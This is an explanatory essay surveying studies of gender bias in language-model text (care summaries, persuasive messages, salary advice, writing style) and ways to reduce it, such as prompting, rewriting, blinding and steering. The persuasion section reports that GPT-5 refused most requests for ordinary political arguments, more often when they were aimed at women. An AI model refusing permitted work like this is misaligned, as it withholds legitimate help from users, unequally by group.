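Several people read a reference before Daniela can lose a job over it, and they usually have other evidence about her. Much of what language models write is not checked this way. A chatbot may suggest what salary she should ask for, and she may simply ask for it. A colleague may send her a message that a model drafted. If she is old and needs help at home, a social worker may read a model's summary of her file before deciding how much care she gets.

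A case-note summary describes a woman, while a persuasive message is addressed to her and salary advice answers her question. Only the summary can therefore have an agency gap in the sense used for letters and biographies. The message can still appeal to her ambition or to her friendships. The advice may vary with her name, her stated gender or the way she phrases the question, and it can differ in something other than wording, such as a sum of money.

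The possible harms differ too. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) uses a distinction from a survey by Gallegos and colleagues. Allocational harm occurs when bias leads to unequal outcomes in what people receive, such as jobs, salaries or hours of care. Representational harm is unfair portrayal, which can demean a group even if it affects no decision. Researchers can find unequal portrayal by comparing texts, though whether it demeans anyone is a matter of judgement. To find unequal outcomes, they have to trace how the texts affect decisions. None of the studies below did this, so any harm to people's pay, care or careers is an inference.

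### Summaries of care records

Rickman took 617 written assessments of older people's needs from a London local authority and used Llama 3 to make a male and a female version of each. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings. The models were BART and T5, both from 2019, and two small open models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. Gemma showed many, and the table gives some of its word counts.

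| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, so the men's contained about one extra physical health term in every five or six summaries. The difference in style was larger. Gemma tended to describe men directly ("Mr Smith has care needs") but, for women, to describe the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs"). In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Rickman also searched for invented diagnoses and found 18 in about 1.6 million checks across all four models, so Gemma was leaving out women's conditions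 rather than inventing men's. About 400 artificial case notes produced similar results.

Rickman did not measure agency, and some of the examples contradict the usual stereotype. In one case, Gemma wrote that a man had a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, but described a woman with the same record as independent and able to look after herself "despite" her limitations. Independence is an agentic trait that would be praise in a job reference, but in a care record it is a reason to offer less help. However, "able" appeared more often in the men's summaries (848 times against 689), so the word counts do not show that Gemma generally made women sound more independent.

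Rickman's main concern is that differences between the summaries could lead to unequal care. Councils give care according to need, and a care manager who reads about a "complex medical history" may act faster than one who reads that the person lives in a town house. But no care manager saw the summaries, and Rickman expects face-to-face assessments to correct some, but not all, of the difference. An experiment could test the effect by giving care managers one version or the other and comparing the hours of care they would approve. So far, the evidence shows only that one of the two newer models portrays men and women unequally.

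Llama 3 8B had the widest gender gap in LABE's professor reviews, but its summaries were even-handed, which is consistent with the idea that supplying facts reduces stereotyping. However, Gemma's summaries were based on the same facts and still treated men and women differently.

### Messages meant to persuade

Models also adjust a message to suit its recipient. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, on 300 requests. Half were for personal messages, such as one asking a coworker to swap lunch shifts, and half were for political arguments, such as the case for lowering the voting age to 16. Each request had two versions, which differed only in whether the recipient was female or male. The models answered in two or three sentences.

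GPT-4o then compared the two answers on 19 features, including agentic and communal language, scoring each feature from −3 to 3 according to which answer had more of it. The researchers ran each comparison twice, with the order of the answers reversed, and averaged the scores to cancel out any bias toward the first answer. Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to measuring agency, but it measures agentic language in the appeal, not in a description of the recipient.

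Across models, texts for women tended to be more communal, affectionate and polite, with more emotional appeals, while texts for men tended to be more agentic and direct, with more appeals to logic. In one example, Llama 3.3 was prompted to persuade a sibling to learn a language. It wrote to a brother that a new language could be a "game-changer" for careers and travel, and to a sister that they would spend quality time together. The bedtime stories that Muthukumarana and colleagues collected were also written for a male or female audience and tended to differ in the same way.

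The scores are better evidence of the direction of the difference than of its size. The researchers told GPT-4o to avoid a score of zero if it could find even a minor difference, so a nonzero score may reflect only a small contrast. Word counts from Llama 3.3 give a better sense of scale. In 150 messages for each gender, "support" appeared 23 times for women and 15 times for men, and "wonderful" appeared 12 times for women and three times for men. The political arguments differed more. "Family" appeared 62 times for women and 32 times for men, and "innovation" appeared twice for women and 27 times for men.

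Volunteers and paid workers who compared Llama 3.3's texts also noticed the difference on average. They picked the version written for a woman as warmer and the one for a man as more practical significantly more often than the reverse. Readers could often tell who the political arguments were aimed at, because nearly all of those for women and most of those for men contained gendered words. But they saw the same pattern in the personal messages, only about one in eight of which contained such words. Readers often disagreed about individual pairs, so a woman who received one of these messages would be unlikely to notice anything unusual.

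The instructions probably widened the gap by encouraging the models to tailor their answers. Every model was told to act as "a skilled rhetorician who knows how to persuade different target groups", and the political requests explicitly asked for an argument "targeting a female audience" or a male one. The study had no human writers for comparison.

Newer models did not consistently show smaller gaps. When the researchers added up the sizes of the 19 average differences for each model, GPT-5's total for personal messages was significantly larger than GPT-4.1's. The pattern of differences also largely held when GPT-5 mini answered in 15 other languages. The size of the gap in each language was not clearly related to gender inequality in the country where most of its speakers live.

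Pauli and colleagues did not study whether the messages worked or hurt anyone. Their results support a claim of representational harm if one accepts that it is demeaning to offer women warmth when men are given reasons. GPT-5 also refused 84.7% of requests for arguments aimed at women and 69.3% of requests for arguments aimed at men. A campaigner trying to reach women would therefore have received less help, which is closer to an unequal outcome. The researchers left GPT-5 out of that part of the analysis because it refused so often.

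### Salary advice and users' names

Salary advice can lead more directly to an unequal outcome, because the user may act on it without consulting anyone. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues asked four models to suggest an opening salary request for a junior or senior specialist in Denver, in one of five fields. Some prompts stated the user's gender (for example, "I am a female"), ethnicity or migrant status. In an earlier study of ChatGPT, *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024), Geiger and colleagues varied the user's pronouns and university.

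Sorokovikova and colleagues report cases in which the models suggested substantially lower salaries to women than to men. Overall, 111 of their 400 comparisons (27.8%) showed a significant difference, when chance would produce about 20. But only 40 of the 400 were between men and women, while 240 were by ethnicity and 120 by migrant status, so the 27.8% does not measure how often gender mattered.

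A "male Asian expatriate" also received significantly higher suggestions than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. This comparison can't isolate gender either, because "refugee" may imply less local experience.

These results concern money, not agency, and the researchers did not observe any negotiations. But if Daniela asks for $5,000 less than Daniel, and the employer settles with each of them halfway between their request and the same first offer, she will earn $2,500 a year less.

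In another of their experiments, the models had to mark a user's answer to a test question as correct or incorrect. Wherever the results for men and women differed significantly, the models marked the woman's answer correct more often, even when it was wrong. This apparent favouritism can also be a disservice, because a student whose wrong answer is marked correct gets worse help.

People asking a chatbot about a salary rarely state their gender, but the chatbot may have their name, which can suggest it. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) reported that ChatGPT had the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time. They took the first message from a large number of real chats, generated new replies under male and female names, and compared the replies. Another language model, which was not shown which reply went with which name,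 judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype.

Random variation can make a pair of replies look stereotyped. Someone who asks for "ECE" projects might mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT picks each meaning half the time whatever the user's name, a quarter of pairs will give education to the woman and engineering to the man, and another quarter will do the opposite. The researchers therefore calculated:

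net rate = share of stereotyped pairs − share of reverse-stereotyped pairs

In this example, the net rate is zero. Across a random sample of English prompts, the net rate was below 0.1% for every model tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate, just over 2%, when users asked for a story. The other models stayed below 1% on every type of task. The quality of the replies did not differ significantly by gender. Preference tuning by reinforcement learning reduced the measured biases by a factor of roughly 3 to 12.

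This is good evidence that a user's name rarely led these models to a blatant stereotype. It is weaker evidence about agency, because the researchers told the judging model to ignore minor differences, and one extra agentic sentence in 20 could easily count as minor. The method also tests only the effect of the user's own name. If Daniela's manager asks for a reference for her, the manager is the user, and the test would not detect a slant against Daniela. Eloundou and colleagues measured portrayal, and they say that they cannot determine the real-world effects of the differences they found.

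### The way a user writes

Changing only the name on a prompt doesn't test the effect of the user's writing style, which may matter more. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles. One used features that linguists have found more often in women's language, including hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" in place of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other was more direct. Four models, including GPT-4, then answered both versions.

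Replies to the women-associated prompts were generally plainer and less formal. On a formality scale based on parts of speech, GPT-4's emails scored 60.2 for these prompts and 63.1 for the direct ones, and its job applications scored 66.0 and 67.7. When Van Koevering and Field repeated the experiment with names added, the job applications read at about grade 13.3 for the women-associated prompts and 13.7 for the direct ones. The paper also describes the replies as shorter, but word counts differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails, and that difference was not significant when they repeated the test.

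A difference of less than half a school grade is small, and plainer writing is often better. The closest measure to agency was a "clout" score based on the balance of confident and tentative words. It was slightly higher in the replies to women-associated prompts, but the difference was not significant. Some evidence suggests that the direct prompts produced more impressive documents. GPT-4 compared 105 pairs and rated the writer of the direct-prompt document as more competent 25 times and the writer of the other document 11 times, but it rated most of the rest as ties.

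Part of the effect may come from differences in what the prompts ask for. In one of the paper's examples, the direct prompt said to compose an email, and the model replied with an email. The women-associated version began "Let's compose an email together", and the model first wrote a few chatty sentences about how it would help. If the scores cover the whole reply, these sentences would make it look less formal even if the email were identical. The rewriting also exaggerated the style. The women-associated email prompts averaged nine hedges each, and people rated the women-associated rewrites as less realistic than the direct ones (3.35 against 4.33 out of 5).

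Van Koevering and Field argue that the models were not just copying the prompt's style, because that style explained at most about a third of the variation in the replies. But even a weak relationship could account for a small difference. GPT-4's replies to the two sets of email prompts differed by only 3 points in formality, while the prompts themselves differed by 15.

They also suggest that models may treat the style as a sign of gender. But telling the model to sign off with a man's or a woman's name had no significant effect, so the models may be reacting to the hedges themselves. Women would still be worse off on average if they hedge more and the plainer replies serve them less well:

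average gap = effect of the style × difference in how often men and women use it

If 30% of women's requests and 20% of men's were in this style, an effect of 0.4 school grades would produce an average gap of 0.04 grades. The disadvantage would affect everyone who writes this way, including men. Van Koevering and Field infer that the replies could make women seem less competent at work, which would be an allocational harm if they lost jobs or promotions as a result. However, nobody outside the research team used the documents.

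### When adapting to the reader helps

Sometimes the fairest reply takes account of who the reader is. People who write casually may want a casual answer, and a care record should mention a mastectomy. Rickman excluded cases like the mastectomy because they have no sensible male version. Pauli and colleagues accept that personalisation can be desirable, and cite research in which models were more persuasive when they had personal information about the people they addressed. Eloundou and colleagues argue that if a detail about users helps predict what they want, using it will satisfy more of them.

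How much tailoring messages by gender helps depends on how well gender predicts what people want. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men prefer a warm message to a direct one. If a model sends warm messages to all women and direct ones to all men, it will suit 55% of people. If it sends everyone the same kind, it will suit 50%. Tailoring adds 5 percentage points, but it turns a 10-point difference in preferences into a 100-point difference in what people receive, and the 45% of women who prefer a direct message never get one.

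The case against tailoring is stronger when the model has to infer someone's gender or background from a name, which Eloundou and colleagues point out is not a reliable guide to either. A user's instruction to "keep it gentle, she has had a hard week" justifies a warm tone without relying on stereotypes, but the words "my female coworker" alone do not.

Critics also worry that millions of tailored messages will strengthen the stereotypes behind them. This is plausible, but none of these researchers measured whether the messages changed anyone's beliefs. A more immediate problem is that tailoring can change the content as well as the tone. Llama 3.3's argument against a carbon tax focused on household bills when written for women and on lost jobs when written for men, so a woman who worked in the affected industry would not have read the argument that mattered most to her.

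## Ways of narrowing the gap

A user who wants fairer letters can change the request or revise the draft, and a developer can change the model. Researchers have tried all three, but few of their tests measured the agency gap, and those that did used small samples. A remedy can also make everyone's letters more agentic without narrowing the gap between men's and women's letters.

### Telling the model to be fair

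The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Anthropic's *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* reports that people could steer models away from stereotyped and discriminatory answers simply by asking. Wan and Chang tried this on LABE by telling the models to "display no biases in language agency across gender or race". They used a random sample of 96 prompts for each type of text.

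The instruction sometimes widened the gap. In Mistral's professor reviews, D rose to 15.27, compared with 8.14 on the full benchmark without the instruction. The share of agentic sentences rose from 39.5% to 47.4% in reviews of women, but it rose more in reviews of men, from 43.6% to 55.1%. In ChatGPT's reviews of White professors, the instruction appeared to reverse the gap, making the reviews of women more agentic than those of men. D went from 5.56 to −16.84, though this result comes from only about 24 prompts.

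Narrowing the gap is difficult partly because the model writes about one person at a time. It can't compare its letter for Daniela with the one it would have written for Daniel, so it has to estimate how much her gender affected the wording and correct for that.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether models can make this kind of correction. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. Some versions stated the person's gender and race and others left them out. Telling the models to ignore this information partly reduced the average advantage of some groups, but it moved individual answers further from the models' blind answers, which are those they gave when the information was left out. On a log-odds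 scale, GPT-4.1's answers were 3.85 away from its blind answers with no instruction, 4.64 away when it was told to ignore gender and race, and 9.24 away when it was told to answer as if it didn't know them. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by default and women under that last instruction.

Success in a simple test may not carry over to real use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that adding details such as a company's culture or a highly selective hiring process brought back gender and racial bias of up to 12% in models that had seemed fair. The neutral prompt in *Contaminated Collaboration* also does not show that instructions work, since the study had no run without an instruction about gender.

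### Rewriting communal sentences

Wan and Chang's other remedy, selective rewriting, revises a draft the model has already written. Their classifier labels each sentence agentic or communal. The model then receives the draft and the labels, finds the communal phrases and proposes more agentic replacements, leaving the rest unchanged. An earlier system, *Controllable Debiasing*, also revised how texts portray people, using information about the power and agency that different verbs imply.

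For example, the original review of Carmen, the invented accounting professor, had nine sentences, four of them agentic. The rewritten version described her as "implementing effective teaching strategies", changed her "unique perspective" to a "unique and strategic perspective", and replaced a remark about making everyone feel welcome with one about a productive learning environment. Four sentences were changed, but the number labelled agentic rose only to five. With the fairness instruction, ChatGPT wrote a different review, in which half the sentences were agentic.

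Wan and Chang compared the original texts, the fairness instruction and rewriting by averaging the variance scores for gender, race and the two combined. Rewriting had the lowest average in five of the nine combinations of model and text, including all three sets of letters. The instruction had the lowest in two, and the original text in two. If the three did not really differ, rewriting would still have the lowest average in five or more combinations about one time in seven by chance.

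The gender scores alone show how unstable the results are. A higher score means a wider difference between men and women, in either direction.

| Model and text | Full benchmark, original | 96 prompts, original | 96 prompts, instruction | 96 prompts, rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, biographies | 38.06 | 21.93 | 29.55 | 6.59 |
| ChatGPT, reviews | 22.25 | 6.35 | 15.50 | 9.91 |
| ChatGPT, letters | 43.56 | 40.99 | 3.15 | 13.33 |
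| Mistral, biographies | 60.29 | 45.08 | 29.22 | 17.40 |
| Mistral, reviews | 36.61 | 0.05 | 103.77 | 31.84 |
| Mistral, letters | 59.06 | 38.76 | 89.50 | 31.16 |
| Llama 3, biographies | 37.10 | 14.28 | 60.12 | 18.47 |
| Llama 3, reviews | 68.31 | 16.26 | 2.85 | 8.92 |
| Llama 3, letters | 44.93 | 21.60 | 27.58 | 1.66 |

The first two columns both measure the models' ordinary output, yet Mistral's reviews score 36.61 on the full benchmark and 0.05 on the sample of 96 prompts. Whether the instruction seems to work therefore depends on the baseline. It raised the gender score in six of the nine combinations compared with the original texts from the sample, but lowered it in six compared with the full benchmark. Rewriting did better on both comparisons, lowering the score in six combinations against the sample and in all nine against the full benchmark.

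Chance probably explains much of this. The 96 prompts are divided among eight combinations of gender and race, an average of 12 per group. If the texts vary as much as the model's essays in *Contaminated Collaboration*, the combined score would be around 30 without any bias, even if the three runs of each prompt count as separate texts. The four best combined scores from rewriting were between 29 and 32.

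Wan and Chang's table of Mistral's reviews before and after rewriting mixes the two samples. The "before" percentages come from the full benchmark, while the "after" percentages match the 96-prompt run. In this table, the agency level rises by about 19 points for both men and women, and D barely changes, from 8.14 to 7.95. But on the 96 prompts, D was only about 0.3 before rewriting, so 7.95 would be a large increase.

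Rewriting should narrow the gap somewhat, because texts about women start with more communal sentences to change. If it turns a share r of communal sentences into agentic ones for both genders:

new agency gap = (1 − r) × old agency gap

On the mixed table's figures, r was 34% for men and 32% for women. An equal rate of one-third would have cut the agency gap from 4.1 points to 2.7, but the slightly lower rate for women kept it at 4.0. Under the formula, the model has to rewrite half of the communal sentences in everyone's letters just to halve the gap.

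Another weakness is that the same classifier picks the sentences to change and grades the result. A rewrite could score well by adding a word like "strategic" without making Carmen sound more capable to a human reader. Wan and Chang did not ask people to compare the versions.

### Warmth and accuracy

Critics could object that rewriting treats warmth as a fault. A hospital choosing a nurse may want to know that patients trust her, and a woman whose letter mentions only her drive and command may face the backlash that Rudman and Glick described. Rewriting can also make a letter false. In the example that Wan and Chang give the model to imitate, "she is always warm and helpful to all her coworkers" becomes a claim that she shows "great leadership in her team". If she has never led a team, the referee has signed a false statement. The prompt does not tell the model to stick to the facts.

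Defenders can reply that employers compare letters. If Daniel's letter for a management job presents him as a leader and Daniela's presents her as a pleasant colleague, she is at a disadvantage even if both descriptions are true. This is a good reason to include her real achievements, but not to invent any. The referee could add the warehouse move to Daniela's letter without cutting the sentence about her kindness, or add a sentence about kindness to Daniel's.

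In *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, Mahesh (2025) tried to produce sentences that were both agentic and communal. The model had to complete a prompt such as "The nurse was" using at least one word from each of two ten-word lists, one agentic and one communal. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 750 example sentences, 99.87% of its output met the requirement. With preference tuning on 750 pairs of better and worse sentences, only about 4.5% did. Software that forced words from both lists into each sentence always met the requirement, but it kept repeating phrases such as "confident and caring".

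Training on examples therefore works well for this narrow task, though the examples came from 18 templates filled with the same words that Mahesh later counted. The sentences were about occupations, not named men and women, so the experiment did not measure a gender gap. In a reference, "ambitious and caring" is weak praise unless the writer describes what the person did.

### Leaving gender out of the request

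Supplying concrete facts gives a model less to invent, but Wan and colleagues found an agency gap even in letters based on identical biographies. A manager can go further and leave gender out of the prompt by describing "the candidate", giving no name, and asking for "they" throughout, then add the name and pronouns to the finished draft. If Daniel and Daniela have the same record, their prompts are identical, and any difference between the drafts is due to chance. No other remedy described here guarantees this, although none of these studies tested the method on reference letters.

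Christian and Mazor tested a similar idea by giving the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves, which would see only what the model passed on. A copy that isn't given a person's gender can't be influenced by it. But GPT-4.1 used the tool in only 24% of cases when told to ignore gender and race, and in 35% when told to answer as if it didn't know them. It also left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of the questions it sent. Users would do better to remove such clues before asking than to rely on the model to do it.

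A model may still fill in the missing gender. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) relies on this by requesting stories about workers without stating their gender, then recording which gender the model gives them. If a model writes about an engineer as a man by default, Daniel and Daniela will both get the draft meant for a man, so there is no gap between them. But if it writes about a nurse as a woman by default, every nurse may get a less agentic draft. Since most nurses are women, women as a group could still receive less agentic letters than men.

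Besides names, details such as a women's college or a period of maternity leave can reveal someone's gender, and the manager's notes may already be slanted. Van Koevering and Field argue that remedies aimed at names and pronouns will not address the effect of the user's writing style. That effect matters less if the manager writes every request in the same style, but it would matter if the manager hedged more when describing women.

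### Hiding gender in a finished text

Other researchers start with a finished text and try to make the gender of the person it describes harder to guess. In *GenWriter*, Soundararajan and Delany (2025) did this for biographies of nurses and surgeons by borrowing sentences written about the opposite sex. They split 500 biographies into sentences and had GPT-4o replace the names, places, dates and pronouns with blanks. To rewrite a sentence about a woman, their system finds the most similar sentence about a man on the same topic, such as education or work, and GPT-4o fills in the blanks with the woman's details. If no sentence is similar enough, the system keeps the original.

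They tested the method by training software to tell nurses from surgeons. For each occupation, they measured:

gap = share of men correctly identified − share of women correctly identified

| Training biographies | Gap for nurses | Gap for surgeons | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.09 | 0.08 | 89.55% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o alone | −0.05 | 0.07 | 85.11% |
| Rewritten by GenWriter | −0.01 | 0.03 | 89.15% |

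GenWriter cut the gap by 89% for nurses and 62% for surgeons with almost no loss of accuracy. GPT-4o alone did worse and added words such as "dedicated" and "highly skilled" that were not in the originals.

These gaps concern how well software recognises someone's occupation, so they don't measure GenWriter's effect on agentic wording. If each borrowed sentence were as agentic as a typical sentence about the opposite sex, replacing half the sentences would close the agency gap, and replacing all of them would reverse it. The method can also add details that the original didn't mention. One nurse's biography gained a reference to undergraduate studies with the university's name left blank, and a surgeon's gained a sentence about her average star rating from patients with the number missing. Someone would have to complete or delete these statements before sending the text to anyone.

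Deleting words that hint at gender also hides people's good qualities and important experiences, as Alexander and colleagues recognise. One of the words they masked in real recommendation letters was "leadership". In the letters they examined most closely, removing it switched the software's guess from man to woman about nine times and from woman to man three times. A tool that hides gender this way would therefore delete evidence of leadership, which is often what an employer most wants to read. Alexander and colleagues suggest that software could instead alert reviewers when a letter contains a lot of gendered language.

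### Changing the model's internal activity

Developers can also alter what happens inside a model as it writes. At each step, the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. Researchers look for a direction v in those numbers that tracks a concept such as gender. If v has length 1, they can set the amount of that concept to a chosen value t:

new h = h + (t − h·v) × v

Here h·v measures how much of the concept is present. Setting t to zero erases the concept, and setting t to a midpoint between the values for men and women gives everyone the same intermediate amount.

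Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an early test of steering against social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, report that their version of steering reduced gender bias. Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, in *Shifting Perspectives*, found separate directions for eight kinds of bias, including age, gender and race. Scores improved by an average of 12.8% on the test questions used for tuning, but by 8.3% and 1% on two other sets, so the benefit may not extend far beyond the test used for tuning.

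Erasing gender from a model can remove its descriptions of people along with the bias. Mahesh repeatedly removed gender directions from Llama 3.1 8B, and 95% of its sentences then contained no agentic or communal word from the lists. Letters like that would have no agency gap because they would hardly describe the person. Wu and colleagues also steered a model's professor reviews, but the reviews had no gap of the expected kind to close. Most letter writers can't use steering because it requires access to the model's internal workings.

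### What a letter writer or an employer can check

A manager can list the candidate's main achievements and decisions before opening the chatbot, then check that each one appears in the draft. This catches omissions that a search for factual errors would miss. The manager should also confirm that every claim about leadership is true, especially after asking for a more confident tone.

The manager can also request a second draft with the gender swapped and compare the two. If only the draft for "Daniel" mentions the supplier crisis, the manager can add it to Daniela's. But a single pair can't show whether the model is biased. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, the share of agentic sentences in the neutral model's essays had a standard deviation of about 16 to 17 percentage points. With that much variation, two drafts would differ by more than 16 points about half the time even if gender had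 no effect.

An employer that offers staff a writing tool can run a proper test by generating many drafts from its own typical requests and changing only the gender. If s is the standard deviation for each gender, the number of drafts needed per gender is:

n = 7.85 × (s² for men + s² for women) / gap²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance threshold. The table uses the variation in those essays, and an employer should replace it with the variation in its own drafts.

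| Agency gap to detect | Drafts needed for each gender |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 43 |
| 5 points | 170 |
| 3 points | 470 |
| 2 points | 1,060 |

Each pair of drafts should describe the same person. If half of the variation comes from differences between the people described, comparing the drafts within each pair halves the number of drafts needed. Labelling errors raise it again. If the classifier shrinks a true gap of 5 points to about 4.2, as its test accuracy implies, the employer needs about 250 drafts per gender instead of 170.

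A test that finds no significant gap may have missed a real one. With 170 drafts per gender, the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way, so a measured gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of 3 points. Testing a remedy takes more drafts, because the gaps with and without it are both uncertain. To detect a reduction of 5 points, an employer would need about 340 drafts per gender with the remedy and another 340 without it. Wan and Chang's test of the fairness instruction and rewriting used about 48 prompts per gender for each type of text, run three times.
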